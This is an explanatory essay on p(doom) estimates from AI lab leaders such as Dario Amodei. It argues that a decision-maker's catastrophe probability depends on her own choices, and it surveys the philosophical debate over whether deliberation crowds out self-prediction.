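# Probabilities of outcomes that one's own choices will shape

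## What the number is about and who helps decide it

A probability of AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or comparably severe and permanent harm. The term p(doom) began as shorthand among AI researchers and the online "rationalist" community, and it spread to newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Reporters now ask scientists, executives and ministers for their figure, much as they might ask an economist about the chance of a recession.

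Some of the people who answer also make the decisions on which the outcome depends. A seismologist who puts the chance of a large earthquake at 10% does not move the ground by saying so, or by anything else she does that year. The head of an AI laboratory who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will go on to decide which models to train, how long to test them and whether to release them, so her figure is partly a figure about herself. (Even the seismologist gets drawn in if the question is how many people the earthquake will kill. That depends on who evacuates, and her forecast is one reason they might.)

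Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has changed how he answers questions about the probability of an AI disaster. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked him what percent chance there was that AI could kill all humans. According to the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei replied that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy, but that a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the future forks, and that the chance of disaster is very low on the right paths but could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability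 of disaster, and says the risk depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Amodei is making a correct point about probability, though a listener could take the answer for evasion, since Cooper asked for a number and did not get one. A few definitions show how far that point applies.

### Credences, options and outcomes

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is 10% likely. Credences depend on what a person knows, so two people can hold different ones without either having made a mistake.

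A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. The probability of C given R is written P(C | R).

An option is an act that the decider believes is open to her and within her control when she chooses. An outcome is what results from the act. Postponing the model by six months can be an option for a laboratory head, but avoiding catastrophe cannot, because she can only choose acts that make catastrophe more or less likely.

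P(doom) is a credence, but people who quote one often don't make clear which outcome they mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, at 10–20% for human extinction, alongside Amodei's 25% for things going really badly, which is a wider event. It also notes that "doom" covers several paths, from misuse by bad actors to loss of control over the systems. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more exact, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his estimate correctly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. In his short statement, Hubinger also doesn't specify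 what laboratories and governments do in the meantime.

### Release or delay

Suppose the head of a laboratory has a finished model and can either release it now (R) or delay it for more safety work (D). Let C be a catastrophe within the next ten years. After studying the test results, she thinks the probability of C is 10% if she releases the model now and 4% if she delays it.

The numbers are made up, but a real laboratory head has argued that the effect runs in this direction. Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’* quotes Amodei's belief that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend could "greatly reduce the risk".

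Now add an outside observer, meaning someone who forecasts the head's choice without taking part in it. The observer accepts both of her figures and thinks, from her record and the commercial pressure on her, that release is 70% likely. To get a single probability of catastrophe the observer uses the law of total probability. Take a set of cases of which exactly one must happen. The probability of an event is then its probability in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case, and added up:

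P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(D) × P(C | D)

= 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% = 7% + 1.2% = 8.2%

The 10% and the 4% are each conditional on a stated act. The 8.2% is unconditional. It averages over everything the head might do, weighted by how likely each course is. Amodei told Cooper he used to give this kind of number.

If p is the probability of release, the sum simplifies to 4% plus p times 6 percentage points. The answer can be anything from 4% to 10%, depending on p.

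| Probability of release | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 70% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

Two observers can therefore agree on every technical fact about the model and still differ by up to six points, just because they judge the head's character differently. If she announces a delay, the 8.2% drops to 4% at once, even if the announcement reveals nothing new about the model. In practice, whether it does reveal something matters a good deal.

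The formula can also be used in reverse: subtracting 4 points from the unconditional figure and dividing by 6 gives the probability of release. A head who publishes all three numbers, 10%, 4% and 8.2%, has therefore revealed that she is 70% likely to release, even if she did not mean to. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes a similar example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence he has that she will be worried must then equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, because the conditional figures are 100% and 0%. The link is just as strict for the laboratory head, but it is harder to see because her conditional figures are 10% and 4%.

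All of this depends on the gap between the two conditional figures. If the risk were 10% whatever she did, the head could answer as the seismologist does. People disagree about how wide the gap is. Amodei's November essay treats it as wide, and points to the safeguards developers put in place, how carefully they train a model and how well they can inspect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some force, because a list of things that affect the risk shows that there is a gap but not how wide it is. Careful builders might bring 10% down to 1%, or only to 9%. In the second case the possible answers span only one percentage point, and it hardly matters which of them the head gives.

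With the gap at six points it does matter. Which value should she hold?

She could copy the observer's 8.2%, but the risk will be 10% if she releases the model and 4% if she delays. The 8.2% average also relies on a 70% forecast that she will release, even though whether to release is what she is supposed to decide. She could say 10% if she has decided to release, but she would then be reporting a decision she has already made. She could say 4% because she is able to delay, but that would describe what she can achieve. If she then releases the model, everyone who relied on the 4% will have good reason to feel misled.

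She can choose well without any of these. The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The decider gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability given that option and adds up the products. She then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a release without catastrophe is worth 10 units to the head, a delay without catastrophe 7 (she loses some sales, and patients wait longer for new drugs), and a catastrophe −100. Release scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Delay scores 0.96 × 7 − 0.04 × 100 = 2.72. On these utilities she should delay, though with a less negative utility for catastrophe she might not. The calculation uses the 10% and the 4%, but not the 70% or the single figure the reporter wants, 8.2%.

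### Four positions

Whether the head can properly give the reporter that figure depends on her role in the decision, and one conversation can cover decisions in which the same person has different roles. Asked in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, Amodei said that his warning did not mean that, which was a statement about his own company's choice. He said that each generation it releases must be properly tested, which concerns decisions still to come. He hoped for an international limit on the speed of AI progress, which only many governments and companies together could set. He also expected other countries to build the technology even if America banned it, which is a forecast of what strangers will do.

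The case is easiest for an outside observer, who has evidence about what the head will do but no say in it, so 8.2% is the right answer given the 70%. But pure observers are rarer than they seem. Hinton does not run a laboratory, and in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* he sees a "significant chance" that AI exterminates mankind. He also says there that "we" could still do a lot to prevent it, and he campaigns for slowing down. If laboratory heads listen, his estimate changes p. An estimate might also make doom more likely. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it stop trying, but he says so in a parenthesis and does not argue the point.

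A laboratory head who forecasts her own later choice is close to the observer's position. Liu and Price illustrate how this differs from making a present choice with the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The proprietor asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His first answer is an order, which she can put on the bill. His second is a prediction about himself, and she cannot charge him if it turns out wrong. Similarly, a head who hears in March that the release decision will fall in June can say that she is 70% likely to release, and 8.2% follows. Unlike other forecasters, she can act on her own forecast. If she dislikes the 70%, she can bind herself in March to a delay, just as the guest could order tomorrow's toast tonight if the proprietor allowed it.

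Sometimes the head is only one member of the group that decides. Suppose that the board votes on release, and that she thinks release is 80% likely if she votes in favour and 50% likely if she votes against. Voting against lowers the probability of catastrophe from 8.8% to 7%, but nothing she can do brings it to 4%. The board can still delay, but a delay is no longer one of her options in the sense defined above. She therefore needs credences about how her colleagues will vote, which nobody doubts she can have, while her own vote remains hers to decide. The probability may also depend on competing companies. Amodei told Cooper that if development goes too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology, and that this too would make the chance of disaster very high. If he is right, the 4% holds only on some assumption about what rivals do during the delay.

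The hard case is the head who is still choosing. Liu and Price ask whether an agent can believe it "70% probable" that she will do something while she is deciding whether to do it. Such a belief is called an act credence. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent should have no act credences about the options she is choosing between, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." If they are right, the head has no value for p and cannot calculate the overall risk. She can tell the reporter only that the risk is 10% if she releases, 4% if she delays, and somewhere in between until she decides. Hájek disagrees. If he is right, she can say 8.2% like anybody else, though the reporter may fairly ask how she can be 70% sure of a decision she has not yet made.

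## Giving odds on your own present choice: the argument from bets

A traditional way to measure someone's confidence in something is to offer her a bet on it. Suppose the reporter asks the laboratory head what odds she would give on a delay. An outside observer could give him odds, but the head hasn't decided yet, so she can take the bet and then make sure she wins it. Spohn and Levi both built arguments for the crowding-out thesis on this oddity.

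### A weak thesis and a strong one

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguished two versions of the crowding-out thesis. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Only the weak thesis allows the head to be 70% sure that she will release the model.

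The weak thesis has attracted many more philosophers, because if the head is already certain that she will delay, she has nothing left to deliberate about. But the thesis can still be disputed. She may be certain that she won't release the model without running a single test because the idea would never occur to her, although nothing prevents her from doing it. Rabinowicz thinks it less controversial to say that an act is closed to someone only if she also believes she wouldn't do it after thinking about it.

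Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepted the split but called the weak thesis false as worded. One reason, which he admitted was trivial, is that the head is certain she will either release or delay, so she does assign probability 1 to one prediction about her choice. His other reason is that a probability of 0 does not mean impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it never settles is still logically possible. Similarly, if the head could release the model at any instant in the coming year, each instant might have probability 0 while remaining open to her.

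Levi's own weak thesis is therefore that a person who is choosing must regard every option as a "serious possibility", one that nothing she fully believes excludes. In his version of the strong thesis, the only predictions about her choice that have a probability are that she will take one of her options (probability 1) and that she will take none of them (probability 0). If she had a third option, such as releasing the model to a few hospitals, she would also have no probability for "I will either delay or release to hospitals only".

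### Measuring belief with gambles

Neither thesis mentions bets, which come in through a theory of what a credence is. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this theory in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) starts from it. Ramsey wanted to measure degrees of belief. He preferred to treat a degree of belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief, and dismissed the idea that it is the strength of a feeling. Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and if she doubted it enough she would stay at home.

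Ramsey's basic tool is a gamble that gives a person one thing, α, if a proposition p is true and another thing, β, if p is false. Its value to her is

P(p) × U(α) + (1 − P(p)) × U(β),

where P(p) is her credence in p and U stands for utility. Nobody can see P or U directly, but anyone can see which gambles she prefers. Ramsey showed that if her preferences among enough gambles fit together consistently, one can work back from them to her credences and her utilities.

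A simple version of the method uses tickets that pay a prize if a proposition is true. A person's betting rate for the proposition is the highest price she will pay for a ticket, divided by the prize. In an example of Rabinowicz's, someone who will pay up to 90 for a ticket with a prize of 200 has a betting rate of 0.45. (Strictly, she should be equally willing to sell the ticket at 90.) The prizes should be small, because for most people the value of a large sum of money is not proportional to its size, or else both price and prize should be in units of utility. The outside observer, who thinks release is 70% likely, will pay up to 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if the head releases the model and up to 0.3 for one that pays 1 if she delays.

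We can try to use Ramsey's method to measure someone's credence about what she is choosing right now. Suppose she is deciding whether to accept a gamble A, which pays her 10 if a coin lands heads and costs her 6 if it lands tails. If her credence in heads is one half, A is worth 2 to her. To measure her credence that she will accept A, we must offer her a second gamble, B, on the proposition "I accept A". B pays her 3 if she accepts A and costs her 1 if she doesn't. But she controls whether she accepts A, so B adds 3 to the value of accepting it. She accepts both gambles, for a total expected value of 5.

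Liu and Price describe her four options in general terms. In the table below, EU(A) is the expected utility of A, γ is what she gets from B if she accepts A, and δ is what she gets from B if she rejects A. The last column applies this to the laboratory head, with delay as A. On her earlier utilities, delay is worth 2.72 to her and release −1. The reporter offers her a ticket that costs 0.3 units of utility and pays 1 if she delays.

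| What she does | General value | Value to the laboratory head |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A and B (delays, with the ticket) | γ + EU(A) | 2.72 + 0.7 = 3.42 |
| Rejects A, accepts B (releases, with the ticket) | δ | −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 |
| Accepts A, rejects B (delays, no ticket) | EU(A) | 2.72 |
| Rejects A and B (releases, no ticket) | status quo | −1 |

Her credence that she will delay does not appear in any row. She should take the ticket and delay, whether she thought a minute ago that a delay was 5% or 95% likely. For her, the ticket is a payment of 0.7 for delaying. The observer, who thinks a delay is 30% likely, would be indifferent about buying it.

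Liu and Price compare Ramsey's model to a bank of switches. A person sets each switch on or off to accept or decline one gamble, and anyone who looks at the settings can work out what she believes. If one switch pays her for the position of another, she has a new reason to set that other switch, and nobody learns anything about her beliefs from that bet. Ramsey seems to have recognized this problem. In a 1929 paper he described an act under deliberation as "something it is within our power to make true or false", in contrast to a question whose answer we are trying to discover. He applied this only to present choices and allowed people to make predictions about their future selves.

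He also held that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. The head can therefore keep her conditional probabilities, 10% and 4%, even if she assigns no probability to release.

### The gain and the odds

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, used bets to argue that a decision model should not assign probabilities to acts. He reasoned that if a person's readiness to bet at suitable odds reveals her credences, her readiness to bet on an act of her own should reveal her credence that she will perform it. But when she can bet on her own act, she looks at what she stands to gain, and the odds don't matter to her.

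Rabinowicz illustrates this with a pair of tickets that also fit the laboratory head. The tickets win if she releases the model, which she likes less than delay by 3.72 units. One costs 10 and pays 15. The gain of 5 lifts the value of release from −1 to 4, which is more than the 2.72 she gets from delay, so she should buy the ticket and release the model. The other costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio of price to prize is the same, but the gain is only 2, which lifts release to 1, and she should leave the ticket alone and delay. If she had a betting rate for release, it would have to give the same verdict on both tickets. (A competitor who wanted the model released could offer her the 15-unit ticket in place of a bribe.)

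Rabinowicz thinks Spohn's reasoning relies on the unstated assumption that the head is certain she will release the model once she has bought the ticket. She would be certain of this if she were certain of her own rationality. But someone who is certain that she will choose rationally, and who can work out which option is rational, is certain what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

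He therefore repaired the argument so that the head only needs to think she will probably act on the ticket. Before she is offered the 15-unit ticket, she thinks release is improbable. After the offer she thinks it probable, because she expects to buy the ticket and then do what makes it pay. The offer has changed the credence it was meant to measure.

Rabinowicz points out that the repaired argument seems to prove too much. If someone offers the head a ticket in March on what she will do in June, the ticket gives her a motive in June, so by the same reasoning she couldn't have credences about her later decisions either, and few people want to deny her those. One way out is to suppose that she forgets the ticket as soon as she has bought it, so it doesn't influence her in June. Forgetting can't remove the ticket's influence on a present choice, because she decides about the ticket and the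 model at the same time. Rabinowicz criticises the crowding-out thesis, but he finds this defence convincing up to a point. He concedes that if every probability must be a betting rate, people have no probabilities for the options they are choosing between.

### How choice becomes vacuous

Spohn's argument needs fairly large gains to change what the head prefers. With a prize of only 1, no ticket on release could close a gap of 3.72, and she would pay nothing for one. For a ticket on delay she would pay almost anything up to the prize. Levi's argument starts from this second fact. He first gave it in 1989, in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, which he reprinted in his 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*. Applied to the head, the argument of his 2007 paper goes as follows:

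1. The head can delay or release, and she prefers delay.
2. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she delays. She now has four options instead of two, since she can combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket.
3. At any price below 1, buying the ticket and delaying is the best of the four. At a price of 0.9 it is worth 2.82, against 2.72 for delaying without the ticket. At a price of exactly 1 she gets back what she paid and is no worse off.
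4. The highest price she will pay is therefore the whole prize, and her betting rate for delay is 1.
5. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will delay.
6. By the weak thesis, someone who is certain that she will delay does not have release as an option.
7. Delay is then the only option she has left, and a rule of rational choice has nothing to exclude.

The last step worries Levi. A rule such as "maximise expected utility" selects, from the options open to a person, the ones she may rationally choose, which Levi calls admissible. In the earlier calculation, the rule required the head to delay and forbade her to release. If release is no longer an option when she applies the rule, the rule gives her no guidance. The same would happen in every choice, because any option the rule would forbid would already be gone. Levi wants people to be able to use such rules for "self-policing",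 which requires some options to be both open to them and wrong. He therefore gives up the assumption that led to this problem, that the head has a credence about her choice which is also her betting rate.

Step 5 is a little weaker than Levi suggests. He argues that she must be absolutely certain that she will delay, because her top price is exactly the value of the prize and not slightly less. But by the ordinary rule of expected utility, a person would also pay the full value of the prize for a ticket on the coin's share of heads settling at one half, and Levi says that this outcome has a probability of 1 without being certain. The difference between probability 1 and certainty matters little when there are only two options, and Rabinowicz is happy in such cases to treat a probability of 0 as certainty that something won't happen.

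Levi's conclusion is also milder than people often think. Rabinowicz had read him and Spohn as claiming that act credences lead to "contradiction or incoherence", and Levi replied that neither of them claimed this. A person can coherently think that she has only one option, as people do when they say they have no choice. The head can also coherently be 70% sure that she will release the model while she is still deciding, as long as she doesn't use that 70% to value bets or anything else. Levi's complaint about such a credence is that it is a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in her deliberation. If she does use her act credences to value bets, they leave the rules of choice with no role.

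### Can she consider the bet on its own?

Rabinowicz's main objection is to the move from step 3 to step 4. The argument shows that the head would be willing to buy the ticket at full price and delay, as a package, but it doesn't follow that she would be willing to buy the ticket at that price on its own. If she has any doubt that she will delay, she should refuse the ticket, because it can lose her money and can't win her any.

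Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate at the same time. If the motorist isn't sure that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate, because accelerating is good if he also swerves but dangerous if he doesn't. In Rabinowicz's view, a betting rate should measure what a person would pay for the bet "period", not what she would pay for the bet combined with the act.

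Levi had two answers. The first is that the doubt does not arise in the case he described. Buying the ticket and delaying is one of the head's four options, and calling it an option already assumes that she will do it if she chooses it. The second is that a bet is "on its own" in Rabinowicz's sense only when the person is not deciding about the act. If the board has taken the decision away from the head and she can only buy or refuse the ticket, her preference for delay should not affect what she pays, and her price can reveal a credence, as the observer's does. Levi had never denied that she could have a credence in that situation, because she would not be deliberating about delay, and it was deliberation that he thought prevents prediction.

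I think Levi is right about the package, and the motorist example does not help Rabinowicz much, since a driver who can choose both movements together has no reason to consider one of them alone. But Levi also says that if the head has a betting rate for delay while she is choosing, it does not reveal a degree of belief that she will delay. That is very close to what Rabinowicz wanted to establish.

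Suppose the head is indifferent between a delay of six months and one of seven, and prefers either delay to release. Rabinowicz lets her buy a ticket on six months or a ticket on seven, but not both. By Levi's reasoning, she should be willing to pay full price for either ticket, since she can choose the delay that makes it pay. Her betting rate would then be 1 for each of two outcomes that can't both happen. Levi agreed that such credences would be absurd, but replied that no rational person would pay full price for both tickets, and that only the rate for "six months or seven" is fixed at 1. This is true of someone who buys both tickets, but Rabinowicz's buyer is allowed only one. This suggests that what she will pay for a ticket depends on what she can do once she holds it, so her price doesn't measure her belief.

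### Credences that bets cannot measure

Rabinowicz drew that conclusion himself. He thinks that beliefs guide action and that betting is a kind of action, but he denies that every credence must match a betting rate. If offering a person a bet changes what they believe, the bet can't measure their original credence, but this doesn't show that they had none. An offer can change beliefs even about events that nobody controls. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, you may suspect that he knows something about it and lower your credence that it will win. Theorists normally set such suspicions aside by imagining a bookmaker with no hidden motives.

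Joyce's *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) also blames a faulty model of how to measure belief, and Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the crowding-out thesis entirely.

Rabinowicz tried to keep some link between act credences and bets by replacing the bet with a commitment. The person agrees to a price and a prize, and promises to buy or sell the ticket, whichever the other party demands. She has no idea which it will be, so the commitment gives her no extra motive to act either way. Suppose the head's credence in delay is 0.3 and the prize is 100. At a price of 40, buying the ticket has an expected value of 30 − 40 = −10 and selling it has an expected value of +10. At a price of 30, both have an expected value of 0. If she follows the cautious rule of judging each choice by the lowest expected utility it might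 have, she will accept the commitment only at a price of 30, which, as a fraction of the prize, equals her credence.

He admits this would hardly ever work in practice, because the slightest hint about whether she will have to buy or sell gives her a motive again. The result also depends on the cautious rule. If she followed Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty, she would refuse the commitment.

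Another problem is that the calculation treats her delay as something that happens with a probability of 0.3, while she is choosing whether to delay. Suppose she chooses the commitment and the act together, as Levi insists she does. If she takes the commitment at a price of 30 and delays, she gains 70 when she has to buy the ticket and loses 70 when she has to sell it, so under the cautious rule she should delay without the commitment. She can delay and take the commitment without risking a loss only if the price equals the full prize of 100, which is again a betting rate of 1, as in step 4. Rabinowicz's commitment measures her act credence only if she can already set her choice aside and look at it as an observer would.

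### If credence is not a betting rate

Liu and Price conclude that the strong thesis holds for present choices if, following Ramsey, we define a person's credences by the bets he would accept. But they add that it is easy to build a model in which the thesis fails. They imagine a person whose phone assistant, Siri, keeps up-to-date probabilities of what he will do, based on data such as his past purchases and restaurant bookings. A model that uses his own credences where he has them and Siri's where he doesn't will include probabilities for the acts he is now choosing between. Those probabilities may not count as his, but the case shows that the strong thesis depends on what we count as a credence and as an agent.

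Many people use "credence" more loosely, to mean how confident someone is, or how confident her evidence entitles her to be. If the head remembers that she released seven of her last ten models on schedule under similar pressure, she still has that evidence when she decides about the next one. The argument from bets shows only that she can't infer her confidence from the bets she would take, so it gives her no reason to ignore her record.

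Spohn's own paper gives some support to the looser view. He begins by arguing that subjective probability and utility are theoretical notions, which can be meaningful without being defined in terms of observable behaviour. Someone who accepts this can hardly reject act credences just because no bet would measure them. But Spohn also rejected them on the ground that they play no role in deciding what to do.

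Levi's worry about vacuous choice is also much weaker without the link to bets. Suppose the head thinks, from her record, that she is 70% likely to release the model. Release and delay are both serious possibilities for her, and by the rule of expected utility she should still delay. The rule therefore excludes an option that she considers likely. The worry returns only if she is certain that she will choose rationally and has already worked out that delay is the rational choice. She would then be certain of delay even if no one had offered her a bet, and by the weak thesis she would have no choice left to make, but someone with her record should not be that certain.

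By Spohn's reasoning, a head who assigns no probabilities to her own acts has no unconditional probability of catastrophe either. Suppose the reporter offers her a ticket that pays 1 if there is a catastrophe, and assume, unrealistically, that she could still collect. She prefers to delay, so she will value the ticket on the assumption that she delays and pay at most 0.04 for it. Another head with the same evidence but less fear of catastrophe might prefer release and would pay up to 0.10. The outside observer would pay 0.082. The most each head would pay is her probability of catastrophe given the act she prefers. A reader who took it for her overall probability would be treating her preference as a forecast of what she will do.

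## Giving odds on your own present choice: usefulness, evidence and agency

Spohn's other complaint is that act credences play no role in a decision. This doesn't depend on bets, so it stands even if a credence need not be a betting rate. In a passage Hájek quotes at length, Spohn argues that a person chooses the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may", and that how much he likes an act depends on what he thinks will come of it and how much he wants that. The laboratory head, for example, compared −1 for release with 2.72 for delay, and a 70% credence that she will release is not used to calculate either figure. Nobody could work out that 70% from her choice or her preferences, and Spohn concludes that a model of her decision should leave it out.

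This is a good reason to keep the 70% out of her calculation, but a weak reason to think that she has no such credence. Hájek borrows one reply from the philosopher Edward Elliott. The head would plainly much rather the model were harmless than dangerous, even though the standard theory doesn't use that preference in evaluating her choice, because her choice can't affect whether the model is harmless. Hájek also notices that people compare how likely they are to take different options while they are still choosing. Someone deciding which wine to order can think he is more likely to have the red than to have the red and then a port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol.

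### Explaining how a decision causes an act

Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, agrees with Spohn that act credences justify nothing. In his 2002 paper, which Liu and Price quote, he calls it "always fallacious" to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He also calls act credences "a kind of epiphenomena", the word Levi used against them. But he thinks they are needed to explain how a decision causes an act.

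His argument separates the decision from the act. Write dR for the head's decision to release and dD for her decision to delay. If she sees both acts as under her control, she must think that deciding on either would lead to it:

P(R | dR) = 1 and P(D | dD) = 1

Joyce calls this condition Efficacy. Now suppose she is also 70% sure that she will decide to release. By the law of total probability,

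P(R) = P(R | dR) × P(dR) + P(R | dD) × P(dD) = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7

So anyone who has credences about her decisions, and thinks her decisions lead to the corresponding acts, also has credences about those acts. Spohn and Levi can accept this and still reject the 70% credence in the decision that the argument starts from.

One way to force it on them is the textbook definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which gives no value if P(B) has none. On that definition P(R | dR) needs a value for P(dR), so Efficacy alone would commit the head to a credence about her decision. But the same definition would cause a much bigger problem elsewhere. Her 10% is P(C | R), so without a value for P(R) she would lose both the 10% and the 4%, leaving her with nothing to tell the reporter and no basis for her choice.

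Liu and Price answer that a conditional probability need not be a fraction. Ramsey thought so, and Hájek has argued for years against using the fraction as a definition. He says that even if a proposition G has no probability, the probability of G given G should be 1. An engineer, for example, can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse under a 60-tonne lorry without any opinion on how likely such a lorry is to cross it. The head gets her 10% from test results in much the same way, so she can have it without forecasting her choice. Hájek rejects the crowding-out thesis, but his view on this point helps those who hold it.

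Joyce's main reason is a model of deliberation. The head's confidence that she will release rises or falls as she finds out how release compares with delay, and she has usually made up her mind when she becomes certain. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sets out a step-by-step version that he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In one form, a person updates her credence in an act at each step by multiplying it by the act's utility and dividing by the average utility of all her options, weighted by her current credences. The rule needs positive utilities, so we add 10 to both of the head's, which makes release worth 9 and delay 12.72 and leaves her preference for delay as strong as before. If she starts at 70% for release, the average is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 12.72 = 10.12, and her new credence in release is 0.7 × 9 / 10.12, or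 62%.

| Step | Credence in release | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 62% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 54% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 45% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 4.4% |

The head's overall figure falls by almost half between the top row and the bottom one because she is moving towards choosing delay, though she learns nothing about the model. The values in between mean little by themselves, since adding 20 to the utilities instead of 10 would slow the whole process down. Act credences are useful here, but the example doesn't show that they are necessary, since Ramsey could describe the same head as having an intention to delay that grows stronger.

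Joyce's slides also include a case, due to the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a person's credence about her own act should affect her choice. She has the chance to shoot King Alfred, and everyone will be better off if she hits him. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss, and 70% of them shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. She knows that 30% of people like her have the lesion. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, so shooting seems to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the more she leans towards shooting, the more she should suspect that she has it. If she is 75% sure that she has it, shooting is worth −5. Joyce thinks that she should not act on the estimate of 4 until she has allowed for this. Her act credence matters because the act is a symptom of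 something that affects its outcome. The laboratory head can ignore her own act credence as long as a leaning towards release tells her nothing about how dangerous the model is.

### Evidence about oneself

The head has a good deal of evidence about what she will do, including her record of seven on-schedule releases out of ten. Huw Price, writing alone in 2007, denied that such evidence exists from the chooser's point of view. Hájek replies that she usually has more of it than onlookers do, because she knows her record and can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. Price later wrote that her authority over her own choice "trumps" any mere prediction. Hájek thinks that if this is right, it is the onlookers who should have no credences.

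Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, took a position between these two. He held that the evidence exists, but that a rational person may ignore it while deliberating and need not make her belief about her own act match it. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis. It covers only the act she is deliberating about now, and only if that act depends solely on her decision. A head whose board can overrule her still has to consider how the board usually votes. If she forecasts in March what she will decide in June, she must base the forecast on evidence.

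Joyce's reason comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who pointed out that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If believing H would make H true, and believing the opposite would make that true, a person may believe either, because she will have evidence for whichever she picks as soon as she believes it. Joyce thinks that a decision is partly a belief of this kind. When the head settles on delay, she comes to believe that she will delay, which helps to bring the delay about, whatever she did with her last ten models. But believing that the model is harmless does not make it so, and her 10% and 4% must still follow the test results.

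The 70% can still be reasonable before she decides. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face saying that face is the winner. The sentence that lands face up is bound to be true, but someone could still have had evidence beforehand about how the coin would land. Similarly, the head's record can support a forecast of her decision even if she is free to decide against it.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. For Joyce, an intention includes a belief about what one will do. For Ramsey, and for Levi as Liu and Price read him, an intention is a different kind of state from a belief. A belief should fit the world, whereas someone with an intention tries to make the world fit it. Liu and Price credit this contrast to Elizabeth Anscombe. They take Levi's claim that a deliberating person cannot predict her choice to mean that she cannot form a credence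 about it from ordinary evidence. Joyce agrees that ordinary evidence does not determine her decision.

Their reading fits what Joyce says about the moment of decision, but it is less convincing for the deliberation before it. In his 2009 slides, he writes that act probabilities during deliberation are "just predictions about future behavior", and he bases them on how strongly the person is motivated at that point. On this view, the head who has reached 62% is making an ordinary forecast from evidence about her own motives. Liu and Price allow that Ramsey, too, could accept credences based on a half-formed intention. Levi's strong thesis rules out such credences while she is still choosing, so part of the disagreement is real.

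Liu and Price think that both sides are responding to a feature of self-knowledge called transparency. If a friend asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran applied the same idea to action. Someone who asks herself what she is going to do normally considers what she has most reason to do, and she knows the answer because she has decided. Liu and Price illustrate this with their guest at the bed and breakfast, who keeps wrongly predicting whether he will have toast the next day. The proprietor asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. When he tries to answer the second question, he ends up considering the first.

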